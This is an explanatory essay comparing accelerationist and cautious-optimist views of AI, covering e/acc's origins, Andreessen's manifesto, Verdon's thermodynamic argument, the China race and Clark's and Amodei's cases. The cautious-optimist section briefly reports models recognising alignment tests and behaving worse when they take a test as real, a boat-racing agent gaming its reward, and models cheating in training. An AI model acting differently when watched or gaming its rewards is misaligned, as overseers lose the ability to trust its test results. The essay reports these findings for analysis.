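# Accelerationism and cautious optimism about AI, and whether naming the risks is more honest

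## The two camps and what they share

Accelerationists and cautious optimists about artificial intelligence both expect very capable AI soon, and both call themselves optimists about it. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who heads the firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his case for speed in 2023 as a "techno-optimist manifesto". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked for "responsible optimism" in Berlin on 22 October 2026, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος του ανθρώπινου* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is in the cautious camp. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* introduces him as expecting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within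 five to ten years. He also wrote in the essay that "building it too fast is reckless", according to Hindustan Times's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*.

What the camps dispute is how likely severe harm is, and whether anyone should slow down because of it.

*Accelerationism* here means the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible because speed itself does the most good. *Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is the online movement that promotes this view. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that tries to do the most good and funds much AI safety research. *Cautious optimism* is the view that AI will probably bring great benefits, that severe harm is a real possibility, and that people should say both and act on both.

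Journalists draw the lines differently. Texas Public Radio, in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, separates e/acc from a "tech right" that wants the same speed for national reasons, chiefly to stay ahead of China. AFP's guide to the factions, which The Standard carried in September 2026, puts Amodei among the "doomers", a mostly hostile word for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. Yet he also forecasts the end of most major diseases, which shows how poorly the popular labels describe what people expect.

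A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI developers call their personal estimate of the chance of doom their "p(doom)". *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms humans in every domain.

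*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. An article in the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), describes the full form, in which a system repeatedly rewrites its own code, design and training without human involvement. Accelerationists and cautious optimists can both look forward to faster research from this process, but cautious optimists worry that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand the systems it produces.

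### From Nick Land to the OpenAI boardroom

The word "accelerationism" is older than the movement. Nick Land, a British philosopher, developed his version in the 1990s. *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, according to which Land sees capitalism as uniquely suited to ending the human species and replacing it with an artificial superintelligence. A left-wing branch, whose best-known writers are Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, hoped to steer the same acceleration towards equality through automation and a universal basic income.

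Silicon Valley adopted the name "accelerationism" without most of the philosophy. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter account, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) in a post that its writer later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the writer was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who had founded the company Extropic. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who looked for allies in e/acc, told Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations. There were memes, blog posts and a loose network of people who had adopted the name.

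Verdon's doctrine draws on thermodynamics and has a religious streak, and critics object that he seems comfortable with machines replacing biological humans. On that point he is not so far from Land. Many supporters ignore this side of the doctrine. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that for him e/acc is about using the wealth that progress creates to solve the problems at hand. The founders rejected fear as the main guide to building technology, but they did not reject safety work as such. Bayeslord, a second pseudonymous founder, called it "reliability engineering" and said that people in e/acc valued it, according to The New Atlantis.

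Accelerationists were reacting to specific public warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. More than a thousand people signed it at the start, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI". According to The New Atlantis, accelerationists found it odd that technologists were raising the alarm over their own product before it had done any demonstrable harm.

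Andreessen answered twice that year, first with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", and then in October with the manifesto, which has 5,200 words in 15 sections. It begins "We are being lied to", and by lies he means the claims that technology takes jobs, lowers wages and degrades society. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, describes the manifesto as often lyrical and poem-like.

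The quarrel was mostly among people who spent a lot of time online until Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's founders had set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, partly out of fear that Google would dominate the field, and the non-profit's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. This unusual structure let a handful of directors with a public mission remove the best-known executive in the industry.

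Accelerationists reacted before hearing an explanation. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. Verdon, still writing as Beff Jezos, said that effective altruists and doomers had "spent their one shot" and that nobody would trust them again. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, wanted Altman reinstated, a new board of founders and investors with money at stake, and the non-profit turned into an ordinary corporation. Altman was back in his job within five days.

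Their reading of the firing assumed more than anyone outside knew. Lichtenberg wrote that weekend that the exact reasons were not public, though several reports pointed to worries about safety. An insider later told Dodds that the directors feared Altman was making it impossible for them to supervise the company. A director could have that concern about oversight whatever they thought about human extinction.

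Altman was also an odd champion for people who thought talk of extinction was absurd. In a 2015 essay he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that NDTV recalled in 2026 in *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. Still, the episode made people take sides in public, under the names "e/acc" and "doomer".

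### Where the main figures stand, and who has moved

Altman has changed his position the most, and more than once. He used to argue that regulation would hinder AI companies, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", which means slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. But in October he told Vanity Fair that society might have to accept "some bad things happening" in return for much larger benefits, as Hindustan Times reported in *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The camps share people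 as well as views. Texas Public Radio lists Brockman, with Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as a founder of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation.

Huang's tone has moved the other way, but his remarks are compatible. In August 2026 he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents this as a hardening. The first remark was advice to a developer who has lost control, while the second gave a probability for one outcome by one year. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate in the CBS interview, and in Berlin he said that anyone who knows they are about to cause harm must stop at once.

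Huang also disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Huang objected on a podcast in October 2026 that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before. That reply weakens his own 10% as a measurement, but it weakens an estimate of zero even more. The two men are also estimating different events, since Hinton's figure covers a broader range of outcomes and has no 2030 deadline.

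Amodei has changed his mind less about the danger of AI than about how fast it should be developed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he complained that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to give people something inspiring to fight for, then devoted the essay to the risks. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

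Sacks has probably given up his post as White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency but kept his influence. In March 2026 President Trump made him co-chair of the council that advises the White House on science and technology, with Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, as members. Fox Business, in *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, reported then that he would also remain czar. By September Texas Public Radio and AFP both called him the former czar. But CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, called him a top Trump adviser on AI that month, and Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, still called him Trump's AI adviser in November.

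The table sorts ten people by their answers to the two questions. It includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose forecast appears in the show notes for Shapira's *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026). Its entry for Amodei uses the opening of his latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Person and present post | How likely is severe harm? | Slow down for it? | Dated statement |
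|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, head of Andreessen Horowitz | Fears overblown | No | October 2023: deaths that blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", in Dodds |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic | Stopping is the greater danger | No | Around the end of 2023: "Acceleration or death are the only two options", in Dodds |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser and founder of Craft Ventures | Fears overblown | No | September 2026: "I think this is becoming a panic", to CBS News |
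| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Zero for the world ending by 2030 | Only where speed compromises safety | September 2026: "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", in Hong |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | New safety concerns, no figure | Care over what to release openly | July 2025: a public letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Serious | Yes, without stopping | November 2026: the risks "depend heavily on the choices" of developers and societies, in Amodei |
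| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | Serious | His company's line: yes, without stopping | May 2026: 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, in Shapira |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Serious, with some harm worth accepting | Yes, since September 2026 | September 2026: "we need to pace the frontier", in NDTV |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Extinction is a risk to take seriously | The statement he signed asks for mitigation and does not mention slowing | May 2023: signs the Center for AI Safety's statement |
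| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain | Serious | Speed up protective technologies first | November 2023: proposes "d/acc", defensive acceleration |

The statements in the table were made at different times. Four date from 2023, before AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside computer networks in the summer of 2026.

The answers in the middle columns don't always match the labels. Altman calls for pacing but is prepared to tolerate some harm, while Huang wants speed but told Fortune that he would accept no cybersecurity incidents, because he thinks better containment and monitoring can prevent them. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem that companies can solve while they build. Amodei also thinks AI can be built safely, but doubts that the safety work will be finished in time at the present pace.

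### Outside the pair

Nobody listed in the table wants development to stop. Amodei has written that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes that sentence in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

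Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the forecast that both camps rely on. He doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI, and for years he has dismissed Hinton and Bengio's warnings of existential danger as overblown.

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models, think the argument is about the wrong harms. They point to biased hiring and facial recognition systems, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some say talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from companies' responsibility for what AI already does.

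## The accelerationist case for going faster

Accelerationists have four main arguments for building AI faster: technology makes people better off, earlier alarms about machines were wrong, physics favours growth, and a slower America would lose to China. Many supporters use them together, but they rest on different assumptions. Someone who sees a real chance of catastrophe could still accept much of what accelerationists say about competition with China and the benefits of technology. The argument from earlier alarms is meant to show that this chance is small. Unlike the others, the physics argument in its original form does not depend on what happens to humans.

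### Growth and the lives it saves

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) names population, natural resources and technology as the sources of growth. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so Andreessen argues that only technology can sustain growth. He also believes that everything good follows from growth. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. On this view, any slowdown causes deaths that AI would have prevented, which is why he compares slowing AI to murder.

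This argument starts from fairly ordinary economics. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis defended the idea that new technology raises productivity, which raises output and, over the long run, incomes. He quoted the economist Paul Krugman, who called productivity "almost everything" in the long run, and a textbook by Gregory Mankiw of Harvard, who ranks long-run growth above unemployment and inflation. Neither was writing about the manifesto. Pethokoukis also cited Carl Benedikt Frey, who blames centuries of stagnation partly on resistance to machines that replaced workers. Frey's point is the closest to Andreessen's, which is that resistance to technology has victims who are hard to see because the inventions that would have helped them don't exist.

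Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value of what they create, with the other 98% going to society. This supports his claim that the public has more to gain from AI than its makers do. But the estimate doesn't measure the harm products cause, which also falls partly on people other than their makers. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, nearly all the loss would fall on people outside the company that built it.

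Joshua Gans, an economist who likes both technology and markets, faulted the manifesto's account of progress, arguing that people improve a technology by attending to what is wrong with it. The Internet existed for decades before it was much use to most people, and Andreessen and other inventors built the web browser because they saw how clumsy the older tools were. A society of pure techno-optimists might therefore progress more slowly. Gans's objection applies most strongly to the manifesto's list of "enemies", which includes "risk management" and "tech ethics". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) similarly argues that without the list, Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovating. It adds that Andreessen's own firm has a written code of ethics.

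The most serious objection to the growth argument is that Andreessen counts the deaths that slowing AI could cause but not the deaths that AI itself could cause. Fortune (2023) raised the second kind, and doubted that anyone serious wanted to slow AI down in medicine. If delaying a life-saving system makes a person responsible for the deaths that follow, as Andreessen's comparison with murder implies, then so does rushing out a dangerous one.

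An accelerationist can reply that the benefits are nearly certain and the catastrophe is speculative. That may be right, but arguments about growth don't show how large the risk is. Without other support for that reply, the accelerationist can't conclude that *any* slowing is wrong, since even a small chance of killing billions of people could outweigh the harm from a short delay. It is still true that delay leads to deaths, and anyone who proposes a slowdown has to weigh those deaths against the danger it would remove.

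Andreessen has restated the case in 2026 without changing much of it. On 1 January his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation between the two men from October 2023. In May the podcaster Joe Rogan challenged him to sell AI to the audience. According to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), he stammered for half a minute and then compared AI to alchemy that turns sand into thought, an image from the manifesto. He gave no example of what AI would do for a listener.

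He was more concrete in June, in a talk with Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he expects AI to give many more people access to expertise in health care, education and law. He also warned that many of the biggest barriers are institutional, such as regulation and infrastructure. If he is right about the barriers, the growth argument for advancing frontier AI faster gets weaker. For example, if licensing rules or an electricity shortage kept a medical AI system out of hospitals, training a more capable model would save few of the patients that system could have saved. Removing the barrier would save them even if developers slowed down at the frontier.

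### The record of earlier alarms

Andreessen made his fullest case that the risk is small in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet each set off a moral panic. The fear of mass unemployment goes back to the mechanical loom and returned with outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. Yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. He considers AI a computer program like any other, so he thinks the alarm about it is probably wrong too.

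This is an argument from a base rate, and Andreessen concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how low a good record can push the probability. If an event has failed to occur in *n* comparable trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). Fifty technologies without a catastrophe give 1 in 52, or about 2%, and a hundred give about 1%. The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that nobody knows anything else about the next one, and people on both sides would dispute that. Still, a clean record of that length would make a catastrophe unlikely but not negligible. The record also suffers from a selection problem, since a civilisation that had destroyed itself with a technology would have nobody left to compile one.

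The record should also include past reassurances. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that Pinker, a psychologist, has found further progress implausible at each generation of GPT models, starting around GPT-2 in 2019. An accelerationist could answer that underestimating what AI can do is a different mistake from underestimating the harm it does. That is fair, but if AI keeps exceeding sceptics' expectations, earlier machines become a worse guide to AI.

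Andreessen then takes up five feared harms, rejects four of them and accepts one.

He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error. Animals evolved to fight for survival, he argues, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. AI "doesn't have goals", he writes, because "it's not alive", and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on the blog of the venture capital firm Point Nine, calls that sentence a candidate for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words.

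The weak step in Andreessen's argument is the inference that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. A chess program isn't alive, but it chooses moves that raise its chance of winning. Warnings about misaligned AI assume only that a system selects actions by their expected results, and that those results differ from what people wanted. Andreessen could make the better argument that people give AI its goals and can correct them, but that depends on how well alignment works, not on whether the machine is alive.

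He also asks what would falsify the prediction of doom. That's a reasonable demand, and people who warn about AI can partly meet it, because researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or resists correction. But nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would escape human control, which makes it equally hard to justify confidence in either outcome.

He answers the fear that hate speech and misinformation will ruin society by arguing that the cure would be worse. He says he watched this happen on social media, where every rule against bad content led to demands for more censorship. He uses "alignment" to mean policing what chatbots say, which is much narrower than the usual sense. He also predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". That is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster, because a machine in that position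 could do enormous damage through ordinary faults, without any hostility.

Andreessen's argument about jobs has standard economics behind it, up to a point. He rejects the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Machines lower prices, he argues, so customers spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. He says wages rise too, because employers pay according to what an additional worker adds to output. He expects the same cycle even if machines take over all existing work.

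Machines may be able to do the new jobs as well. If an AI system drafts a contract for one dollar and a lawyer needs an hour to produce an equally good one, no client will pay the lawyer more than a dollar for that hour. In the manifesto, Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. This gives people something to sell as long as machines are scarce enough to have better uses elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn a living from what they sell.

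Andreessen dismisses the fear of extreme inequality, arguing that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to build cheaper models. This argument explains well why most people will be able to use AI, but it explains much less about who will receive the profits. A person could have free access to an excellent chatbot and still have no income. Andreessen blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks governments keep new technology out.

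He does accept that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks a ban is hopeless because the mathematics and code are everywhere, so he wants the authorities to enforce existing laws and use AI to defend against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Here his case for speed depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, rather than on the alarm being false. That seems more plausible for software, where a defender can repair a flaw in hours, than for a new disease, which keeps spreading while people make and distribute a vaccine.

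### The physics of acceleration

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, argues that life emerged because matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and disperse energy. He infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better. In his view, intelligence, companies and markets all speed up the process, which makes capitalism itself a kind of intelligence. He concludes that people should help the process along and follow "the will of the universe".

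The physics needs some unpacking. *Free energy* is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel. *Entropy* is, loosely, a measure of how dispersed energy has become, and a system that uses free energy and gives off heat raises the entropy of its surroundings. Verdon draws on Jeremy England, a physicist who studies systems that an outside source keeps supplying with energy, like a pond in the sun. England builds on a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999, which in simplified form is:

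P(A → B) / P(B → A) = e^ΔS

The left-hand side compares the chance that a system goes from state A to state B with the chance that it retraces the same path backwards. ΔS is the entropy the forward process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong contributor illustrates this with billiards. For the balls to retrace their paths, the atoms in the cloth would have to return the heat they absorbed through friction as a well-aimed push. Nobody will ever see that happen, because even one shot produces an astronomically large ΔS.

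England then compares two states that a system might end up in. On the LessWrong contributor's reading, four things determine which is more likely: how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily each could revert, how much energy the system absorbed and dissipated on the way there, and how consistent that dissipation was across the possible paths. If the other three are equal, more dissipation makes a state more likely. England calls this *dissipative adaptation*. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes it as a tendency for the most likely and lasting states to have a *history* of exceptionally high energy absorption followed by heat loss.

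England and his co-authors concluded in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) that ordered, stable structures far from equilibrium must have absorbed and dissipated a lot of energy while they were forming. Verdon uses this account of how structures formed to predict that they will capture ever more energy. But Crooks's relation shows only that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its reverse. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes the objection that this doesn't imply the path is more likely than every other path from the same starting point. England, with Kachman and Owen, also simulated a toy chemical system that settled into states less able to absorb energy than its earlier ones.

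The theory is even harder to apply to the whole universe, because it requires an outside source of energy. The Earth has the Sun, but as far as anyone knows, nothing exists outside the universe. Even on Earth, life adds little to the total entropy produced, because bare soil also turns sunlight into heat. The LessWrong contributor points out that Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy as the Earth and is lifeless. Black holes also produce far more entropy than living things do, so maximising entropy would mean throwing the Earth into one. In a ranking of what holds the observable universe's entropy, the boundary of the observable universe comes first, followed by black holes, with stars tenth, 44 orders of magnitude below the boundary.

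Even if all the physics were right, Verdon would still have to get from what nature tends to do to what people ought to do, and no law of thermodynamics covers that step. For most of history nature killed a large share of children, and people were right to fight it. A reader commenting on Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. There is also no need to urge people to serve a natural tendency that nobody can resist, and if they can resist it, they need some other reason to go along with it.

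Verdon offered such a reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Life and consciousness are precious, he said, and the options are "to grow or die", so people who value them have a duty to expand them. He also felt responsible to the future people whom a larger civilisation could support. Many people would accept at least part of that. But it is an ethical premise, and once he adds it, his argument depends very little on the physics and mainly on whether building AI as fast as possible protects the life he values.

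His notes make that less clear. They state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence doesn't have to live in bodies. By that standard, a future in which machines have replaced people could count as a success. The argument can then hold at any level of risk to humanity, but only because success no longer requires human survival. In the interview, Verdon was gentler and said he expects people to augment themselves with AI.

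The interviewer, Lex Fridman, raised with Verdon an objection from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection may favour AI systems over humans. Verdon replied that the market does the selecting, because people pay to run the systems that are useful to them, much as people once bred wolves into dogs. That is a decent reply while people are the customers, but it fails if AI systems come to run the companies and make the purchases.

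Verdon also declined to give a p(doom), saying that the future is too chaotic and that small uncertainties grow exponentially. Yet he told Fridman that by the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". If chaos rules out an estimate of doom, it should also rule out that forecast, unless the thermodynamic argument works, which it doesn't seem to.

### Competition abroad and at home

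The race with China gives accelerationists an argument that doesn't depend on AI being safe. Andreessen ends the a16z essay by naming a Chinese victory as the greatest AI risk. He writes that China's rulers want AI for authoritarian control of their population and intend to spread it through 5G networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. Guzman (2023) quotes his summary of the goal, "We win, they lose," in a Fortune report on the essay.

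The argument has three premises. Advanced AI will largely determine which countries are powerful, China is close enough to take the lead if the United States slows down, and Chinese dominance would be worse than the extra danger of going fast. If all three are true, the United States shouldn't slow down alone.

Other prominent advocates of speed share much of this. Sacks signed the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race". Huang agrees that America must win but has argued that it wins when developers everywhere, including in China, build on American chips. Supporters of export controls share the goal of winning but want to deny China those chips.

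The argument from competition with China can hold even if AI poses a real risk of catastrophe. If Chinese developers will build dangerous systems anyway, an American pause leaves much of the danger in place and gives up influence over it. The argument is stronger when the worry is misuse, because it then matters a great deal who has AI. It is weaker if nobody can control the most capable systems, because it then hardly matters which country builds them first. A race would also leave both countries less time to find out whether control is possible.

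The disagreement is over how likely and how bad each outcome is, and whether China would slow down too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of Chinese dominance by 20 percentage points. Slowing down is then worth it for anyone who thinks losing control would be more than four times as bad as Chinese dominance. It is not worth it for someone who puts the chance of losing control near zero. If China slowed down too, most of the added risk of Chinese dominance would disappear.

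If the two countries agreed to that, AI hardware's dependence on a few companies would make it easier to check whether each was keeping the agreement, although chips already in use would be harder to trace. Nvidia dominates the chips, TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer, and ASML makes the lithography machines. Verdon complained to Fridman about these bottlenecks, which he sees as a threat to open competition. They also make Andreessen's claim that stopping the spread of AI would take a world government to monitor every computer look exaggerated for the most capable models.

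Verdon argues for competition more for the sake of freedom than national power. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks is the concentration of AI in very few hands, especially in a cartel of large companies and the government. He wants open-source models to stay close behind the leading companies so that nobody can get far ahead.

Verdon connects this to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. If every member is equally fit, selection can't raise the average. Verdon infers that regulators who force everyone to do things the same way slow down improvement, and that they understand society too poorly to steer it anyway. "Fitness" in Fisher's sense means success at reproducing, so the theorem doesn't imply anything that people would call progress.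 But the case for trial and error doesn't depend on Fisher. Trial and error works when everyone else can survive a failure and learn from it, as they can when a start-up fails, but that might not be true of a disaster with a superintelligence.

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made a business version of the same case in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups, which they consider vital to American technological supremacy. Mike Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks this is unconvincing because Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Andreessen's firm also has some political influence. Spider's Web recounts a Bloomberg report from February 2026 that White House officials call the firm first before doing anything related to AI, which the White House denies. Masnick's point hurts Andreessen's credibility more than his argument,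 because a rule that costs every developer the same amount is still easier for Meta to afford than for a company of ten people.

A harder problem is that openness conflicts with the race against China, because Chinese developers can download an open American model as easily as anyone else. Verdon answers that variety and free markets are America's main advantage, and that closing AI off would give that up. He may be right about innovation, but this doesn't address misuse. Wide access protects against a government or company monopolizing AI, but it adds to the danger that any one of millions of users could make a pathogen. If misuse is the main danger, the case for openness depends on Andreessen's bet that defenders will keep up.

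## The cautious optimists' case for building with warnings

Cautious optimists doubt that defenders will keep up with attackers without deliberate effort. They accept most of the accelerationists' forecast and want companies to keep building AI, but with conditions. Jack Clark wants companies to tell the public what worries them, Dario Amodei wants safeguards and laws, and Vitalik Buterin wants protective technology to arrive before dangerous technology.

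### Clark's boat

Clark was a technology journalist before he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter in October 2025. Clark (2025) calls himself a technology optimist, meaning someone who thinks people can build artificial general intelligence and may do so soon. This forecast leaves open whether the results will be good. He is also optimistic about alignment, though he says success isn't certain.

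Clark came to the forecast reluctantly, after a decade of watching more computing power produce better AI. In 2012 a team won an image-recognition contest by using more data and computing power than anyone before. AlphaGo beat the best human Go player after using computing power to play for the equivalent of thousands of years. The GPT models followed. Clark sees no technical obstacle ahead, and he expected the leading laboratories' spending on infrastructure to rise from tens of billions of dollars in 2025 to hundreds of billions in 2026.

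Andreessen could agree with all of that, but Clark disagrees with him about what else the larger systems do. Clark argues that developers "grow" these systems more than they design them, because developers set up the conditions and training produces something too complex for anyone to have planned. Each larger system does more useful work in tests and also shows more *situational awareness*, meaning that it behaves as though it knows what it is and what situation it is in. Anthropic recorded a jump in this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had released the month before the speech.

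This matters mostly because it makes testing less reliable. Amodei reports that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of another model so that it would treat a test as real, it behaved worse. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass the test and still behave badly in use. If models get better at spotting tests as they get more capable, developers will know less about their behaviour as that behaviour matters more. That seems like a good reason for fear, whether or not the model is conscious. Clark says his policy ideas would be the same if the model were only acting the part of a person.

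His other main example is a program trained to play a boat-racing game. He and Amodei described it in a blog post in December 2016, when both were at OpenAI. They wanted the program to finish the race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to get a high score without finishing. The boat hit a barrel that gave points, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again, indefinitely.

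Clark goes too far when he claims that there is no difference between that boat and a language model trained to be helpful. Amodei, by contrast, thinks language models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and he doubts that they pursue any single narrow goal. But Anthropic's models have also found ways to cheat in training, so they share the boat's basic fault.

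Clark also worries that AI has started to help build its successors. In October 2025 he said AI was improving "bits of the next AI" with increasing autonomy. A couple of years earlier, it had only sped up programmers a little. If a system with goals its developers didn't intend does much of this work, it could pass those goals on to its successors.

Clark presents this through a childhood memory of seeing shapes in his dark bedroom. When he turned the light on, they were a pile of clothes or a bookshelf. With AI, he says, people turn the light on and find "a real and mysterious creature". The image goes further than his evidence supports, because a machine can be unpredictable without being anything like a creature. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires no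 drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Clark's evidence doesn't show that AI is more than a tool, but it does count against the claim that control requires no breakthroughs, because people normally find out whether a tool is safe by testing it.

Clark's recommendations are mild compared with the imagery in his speech. He wants AI companies to tell many more people what worries them, and to listen to labour groups and religious leaders. He also wants the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, children's mental health and misaligned systems. David Sacks attacked the speech as a bid for favourable regulation. Yet someone who thinks the danger is small could support most of these requests, since honest data would help to show that. Their weakness is that published test results become less informative if models can detect that they are being tested.

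### Amodei on what there is to gain

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei describes what AI could do if everything goes right. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

He doesn't think such a system would transform the world overnight. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and being cleverer wouldn't help physicists much when they have too little data. So he asks how much more intelligence would help with each task, just as an economist asks how much another pilot helps an air force short of planes.

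In biology he thinks it helps a lot. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He takes the delay as a sign that ideas were scarcer than equipment, and thinks more talent could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more.

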